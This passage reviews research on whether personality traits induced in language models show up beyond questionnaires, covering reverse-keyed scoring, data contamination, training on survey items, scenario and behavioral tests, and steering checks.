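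A questionnaire score counts as evidence of a trait only if the answers are coherent, but coherence isn't enough, because a questionnaire samples only how a model describes itself. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) treats personality as a pattern in behavior and language, not as an inner cause. By that standard, a model has an induced trait if the pattern also appears in situations that don't ask about the trait. A model that showed the pattern everywhere wouldn't be faking, regardless of what produced the pattern.

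### Producing the right answers on request

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested how well 21 models know four questionnaires: the BFI-44, the PVQ-40, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad. Three of their tasks bear directly on the reverse-keyed check:

- The model picked the trait or value that an item measures from a list. The mean F1 score was .94, compared with about .2 for random guessing on the BFI-44.
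- The model saw an item, its trait and the response options, and stated how many points each option earns. To do this correctly, it had to flip the reverse-keyed items. The mean error was 0.01 points for GPT-5 and 2.29 for Llama 3.1 405B.
- The model saw an item, its trait and a target score, and chose the option that would earn that score. The targets were the lowest, middle and highest scores on the scale. GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, and the 21 models together by 0.45.

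The BFI-44 results are the most useful here, because 16 of its 44 items are reverse-keyed.

| Mean error on the BFI-44 | Scoring the options | Hitting a target score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.25 | 0.53 |
| Random guessing | 1.60 | 1.73 |
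| Treating every item as forward-keyed | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The last row follows from the scoring key. On reverse-keyed items, a model that never flips its answers misses targets of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 points, an average of 2.4. Its average error over the whole questionnaire is therefore 16/44 × 2.4 ≈ 0.87. If the targets are only 1, 3 and 5, the misses are 4, 0 and 4 points, and the overall error is 16/44 × 8/3 ≈ 0.97.

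Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite apparently scored every BFI item as forward-keyed. Its scoring error matches the 0.87 exactly in every run, and it made no scoring errors on the PVQ-40 or the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, neither of which has reverse-keyed items. A model like this would struggle to fake a trait on a balanced scale, and the reverse-keyed check would probably detect the attempt.

GPT-5 would pass the check if someone asked it for the top score on every item. It would answer 5 on forward-keyed items (F = 5) and 1 on reverse-keyed items (R = 1), which gives a trait estimate of 5 and a bias estimate of 0.

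Llama 3.1 405B's scoring error is larger than guessing would produce and close to 2.4, the error from scoring every item backwards. But the model hit the targets fairly well, so it may have understood the items and listed the points in the wrong order.

### Ability and actual faking

Han and colleagues told the models which trait each item measured and what score to aim for, and reminded them to apply reverse-coding where necessary. The results therefore show what the models can do when instructed, but don't show that they do it unasked.

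A prompt such as "You are extremely extraverted" names the trait and implies the top score, so a model that understands the items can work out which answers give that score, including on the reverse-keyed items. This ability alone could account for the scores of 5.0 in *BIG5-CHAT*, where the prompt named the trait.

The study's title refers to contamination, the presence of the questionnaires in the models' training data. But a model can recognize that "Is talkative" is about extraversion without having memorized the item. Song and colleagues' rewritten BFI items were new, and models still recognized the trait with an F1 of .68.

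Han and colleagues tested whether models remember questionnaire items, with mixed results. They gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item number, asked for the exact wording, and compared the embeddings of the answer and the real item. The average similarity was 0.31. Replacing the model's answer with a short definition of the trait gave an average of 0.32, so the typical model showed no sign of remembering specific items.

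GPT-5 was an exception, with a similarity of 0.67 on the BFI-44. A second model rated its reconstructions 5.74 out of 6 for closeness to the originals, while 17 of the 21 models averaged about 2 or less. GPT-5 also filled in the most important word of a BFI item 84% of the time, compared with an average of 34%.

New items therefore protect against memorized answers but not against a model that reads each item and works out what an extravert would answer.

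### Training on the questionnaire itself

A developer who trains on questionnaire items can build a passing result into the model. Cho and colleagues did this openly in FATE-5, as one part of their training. They call it a survey loss. (A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the desired output, and training tries to make it small.)

They drew 200 random personality profiles, each with a target level t between 1 and 5 for every trait. For each target, they calculated the answer that the scoring key implies:

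answer to a forward-keyed item = t, rounded

answer to a reverse-keyed item = 6 − t, rounded

If the target for Extraversion is 4.2, the correct answers are 4 for "Is talkative" and 2 for "Tends to be quiet". The two answers always add up to about 6, so the bias estimate is close to 0 by construction. Passing the reverse-keyed check on these training questionnaires is evidence only that the training worked.

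Cho and colleagues kept the BFI-2 and the Ten-Item Personality Inventory for testing and worded them more conversationally. The typical error on these was 9 to 12 points out of 100, far below the 28.9 expected from always answering at the midpoint. But the BFI-2 repeats some BFI items word for word, including "Tends to be quiet", so part of the test wasn't new.

The conversation results are stronger evidence that the training changed more than the models' questionnaire answers. Llama 3 8B, one of the three models, was also trained without the survey loss. Three language models then judged which of two speakers in a dialogue showed more of a trait. Their accuracy was 75.3% with the survey loss and 51.3% without it, about what guessing would give, so learning to answer the questionnaire evidently changed how the model talked.

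That result seems specific to the method. PsychAdapter, another method, trained on the same dialogues but without any questionnaire answers, reached 77.0% with the same judges. Its questionnaire error was 28.8, no better than always answering at the midpoint.

Activation steering produced the same mismatch between dialogue and questionnaire. Human judges identified the trait in steered dialogues 78.5% of the time, almost the same as for FATE-5, but the questionnaire error was again 28.8. The steered dialogues also scored only 20 out of 100 for naturalness. A model can show a trait in conversation and still get an inaccurate questionnaire score. A failed check is a reason to distrust the score, but it doesn't prove that the trait is missing from everything the model writes.

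Training on questionnaire items doesn't guarantee success. Rajput and colleagues included part of the questionnaire in training and still matched at most 2 of 32 personality profiles.

### Advice in everyday situations

Researchers have tried to measure something closer to behavior by replacing self-descriptions with scenarios. Lee and colleagues built TRAIT, the multiple-choice test that researchers later used for trait adapters, by expanding 71 statements from the BFI and the Short Dark Triad into 8,000 items with help from GPT-4. In each item, a user describes a situation and asks for advice. Two of the four options suit someone high in the trait, and two suit someone low in it. For example, one user walks to clear their mind but finds the walks less peaceful when they invite friends. The options include continuing to walk with friends and starting to walk alone.

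Lee and colleagues told eight models to be high or low in each trait and counted how often the score moved in the right direction. For the Big Five traits, it did so in 77.5% of cases on TRAIT and 45.0% on the BFI. Refusals could account for much of the difference, because the models refused 31% of the BFI questions even in multiple-choice form, and none of the TRAIT questions. The difference therefore doesn't mean that the prompts changed the models' choices on TRAIT more than their self-descriptions on the BFI.

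Some traits were also harder to induce than others. On a scale where 100 means the model always chose as instructed, four models averaged 72.3 when told to be high in Neuroticism and 85.1 when told to be low in it.

TRAIT's scenario items are less direct than "I am outgoing", but a model can still tell which option fits a trait. Two psychology professionals reviewed a sample of 200 items and correctly judged whether an option was high or low in the trait 97.5% of the time. Such clear options are good for the quality of the test, but they also make faking harder to detect. A model that can hit a target score on the BFI can probably do so on TRAIT too.

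TRAIT also shows why a test needs many situations. Lee and colleagues wrote five scenarios for each trait description, such as preferring sociable hobbies to solitary ones. For Extraversion, models chose the same kind of option in all five scenarios for only 13.9% of the descriptions, and split three to two for 53.1%. Choosing at random would give 6.25% and 62.5%. Someone who used only one or two scenarios could easily mistake a chance result for a trait.

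### Card games and moral dilemmas

The behavioral tasks in *The Personality Illusion* have no obvious connection to a questionnaire. In one, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties. In another, it answers a moral dilemma and then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. The remaining measures cover implicit bias, how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and whether its confidence changes when it reviews an answer.

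*The Personality Illusion* found that only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in studies of people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model had 82% of its links in the human direction, but most of the other 11 models showed nothing similar.

The experiment with induced traits is more relevant here. It used prompts that described either an agreeable character or a self-controlled one, with three versions of each. The researchers then measured how well a score predicted whether the model had received the character prompt. A coefficient near 0 means the score did not help predict this.

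| Prompted character | Matching questionnaire score | Behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (giving in to the user's opinion) |
| Self-controlled | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

The prompts changed the questionnaire answers much more than they changed these two behaviors. They may still have affected other behaviors. An agreeable person can be kind and patient without giving up a moral view as soon as someone disagrees, so giving in to the user isn't an ideal test of agreeableness.

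The Big Five may also be too broad to predict any single behavior. In people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behavior rarely exceeds .20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared Big Five items with questions about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game.

Eleven models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation. Answers to the task-specific questions correlated with behavior at .40 on average across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. On each of these tasks, the Big Five trait that correlated best with behavior reached only .06 or .07, and none of these correlations differed significantly from zero. Of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait, 3 were significant, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

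There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison. First, the experiment didn't assign the models a character and varied only the temperature, random seed and system prompt, so a model's Big Five scores may have hardly changed, and a score that doesn't change can't correlate with anything. Second, the task-specific questions may have influenced the behavior they were meant to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a policy after being asked to evaluate it, and that for sycophancy, the link between answers and behavior disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations.

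In one experiment, assigning characters to models by prompt made their questionnaire answers more consistent from one conversation to another but didn't bring their behavior into line with those answers. Stable answers therefore can't replace a behavioral test.

### Evidence that questionnaire scores predict text

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They wrote prompts from 104 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "silent", with qualifiers that set a trait to one of nine levels. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered the IPIP-NEO and wrote social media posts, using the same 2,250 prompts for both tasks. An automated tool then estimated the personality expressed in the posts.

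The questionnaire scores and the estimates from the posts correlated at .67 on average, compared with .38 for people. Serapio-García and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire measures a personality that also shows up in the model's behavior.

But the prompt could produce this correlation by itself. Suppose the questionnaire score correlates with the prompted level at .90 and the posts correlate with it at .75. If the score and the posts have nothing in common apart from the prompt, they will still correlate at

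.90 × .75 ≈ .68

These are round numbers close to the published ones, some of which come from different subsets of the prompts, so the match with .67 is only approximate. The match still shows that a correlation of this size doesn't require a lasting trait that affects both. People don't receive a description of their personality before they write a post, so .38 is a poor comparison.

The study is still good evidence that trait prompts can change more than questionnaire answers. The prompted trait level correlated with the personality in the posts at between .68 and .82, depending on the model.

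But a social media post is close to a self-description. When Flan-PaLM 540B played a highly neurotic character, its most frequent words included "depressed", "stressed" and "nervous". These results and those of *The Personality Illusion* can both be right if trait prompts change how a model talks more than what it decides. FATE-5 also fits this account, since it succeeded in conversations about topics chosen to bring out each trait.

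### Checks that can separate the two

A developer who has compared F and R before and after training can run three more checks. The table shows the expected results for three models that all pass on a familiar questionnaire.

| Model | New questionnaire | Reworded items with the same key | Tasks that don't mention the trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorized the answers | fails | fails | no change |
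| Works out what the trait implies for each item | passes | passes if it recognizes the trait | no change |
| Has the trait | passes | passes | changes as the trait predicts |

A new questionnaire must be absent from the model's pretraining data as well as its fine-tuning data. The BFI-2 has been public since 2017, so a base model may have been trained on it before a developer sets it aside for testing. Agreement between two well-known questionnaires isn't enough to show that a model has the trait either. GPT-4o's scores on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI correlated at .90 in Serapio-García and colleagues' study, but a model that can identify what both questionnaires measure would produce the same result.

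Reworded items like those of Song and colleagues need to be tested on people first, because if an item no longer measures the trait, a model that has the trait would appear to be faking it.

Only the behavioral tasks separate the second model in the table from the third. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on tasks with and without a personality prompt, a design that suits prompted traits. A developer can adapt it to a trained trait by using the same control model as for the questionnaire, but should decide in advance which behaviors ought to change. For example, an extraverted model might suggest more group activities, but it shouldn't become worse at arithmetic.

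The effects may be small, so these tests need a lot of data. Detecting a correlation of .20 in four out of five attempts takes about 194 independent observations. Kocielnik and colleagues had about 54 for each model and task, which is too few to judge a single model. Combining the 11 models gives a much more precise estimate.

*From Representations to Behaviors* shows how to combine several of these checks for activation steering. For each trait, the researchers wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation that differed in the trait, using a situation for each pair. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into separate features, to find one feature per trait that was active mostly for one side of the pairs.

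Next, they paraphrased all the pairs. The Conscientiousness feature had been active for 347 of the high-trait reactions and 31 of the low-trait ones. After paraphrasing, the counts were 349 and 20. The counts for the Neuroticism feature went from 322 and 48 to 252 and 101. The difference shrank by almost half, which suggests that this feature depended partly on wording.

Finally, they strengthened or weakened each feature while the model answered TRAIT items in its own words and worked through a set of social tasks. They also counted incoherent answers, because steering that breaks the model can look like a change in personality. The model's choices on TRAIT moved in both directions as intended, and its performance on the social tasks improved in some respects and worsened in others, broadly in line with research on people. The model was small, with 8 billion parameters. However, the social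 tasks didn't require it to describe its personality, so knowing a questionnaire's scoring key couldn't have produced the changes in its performance on them.
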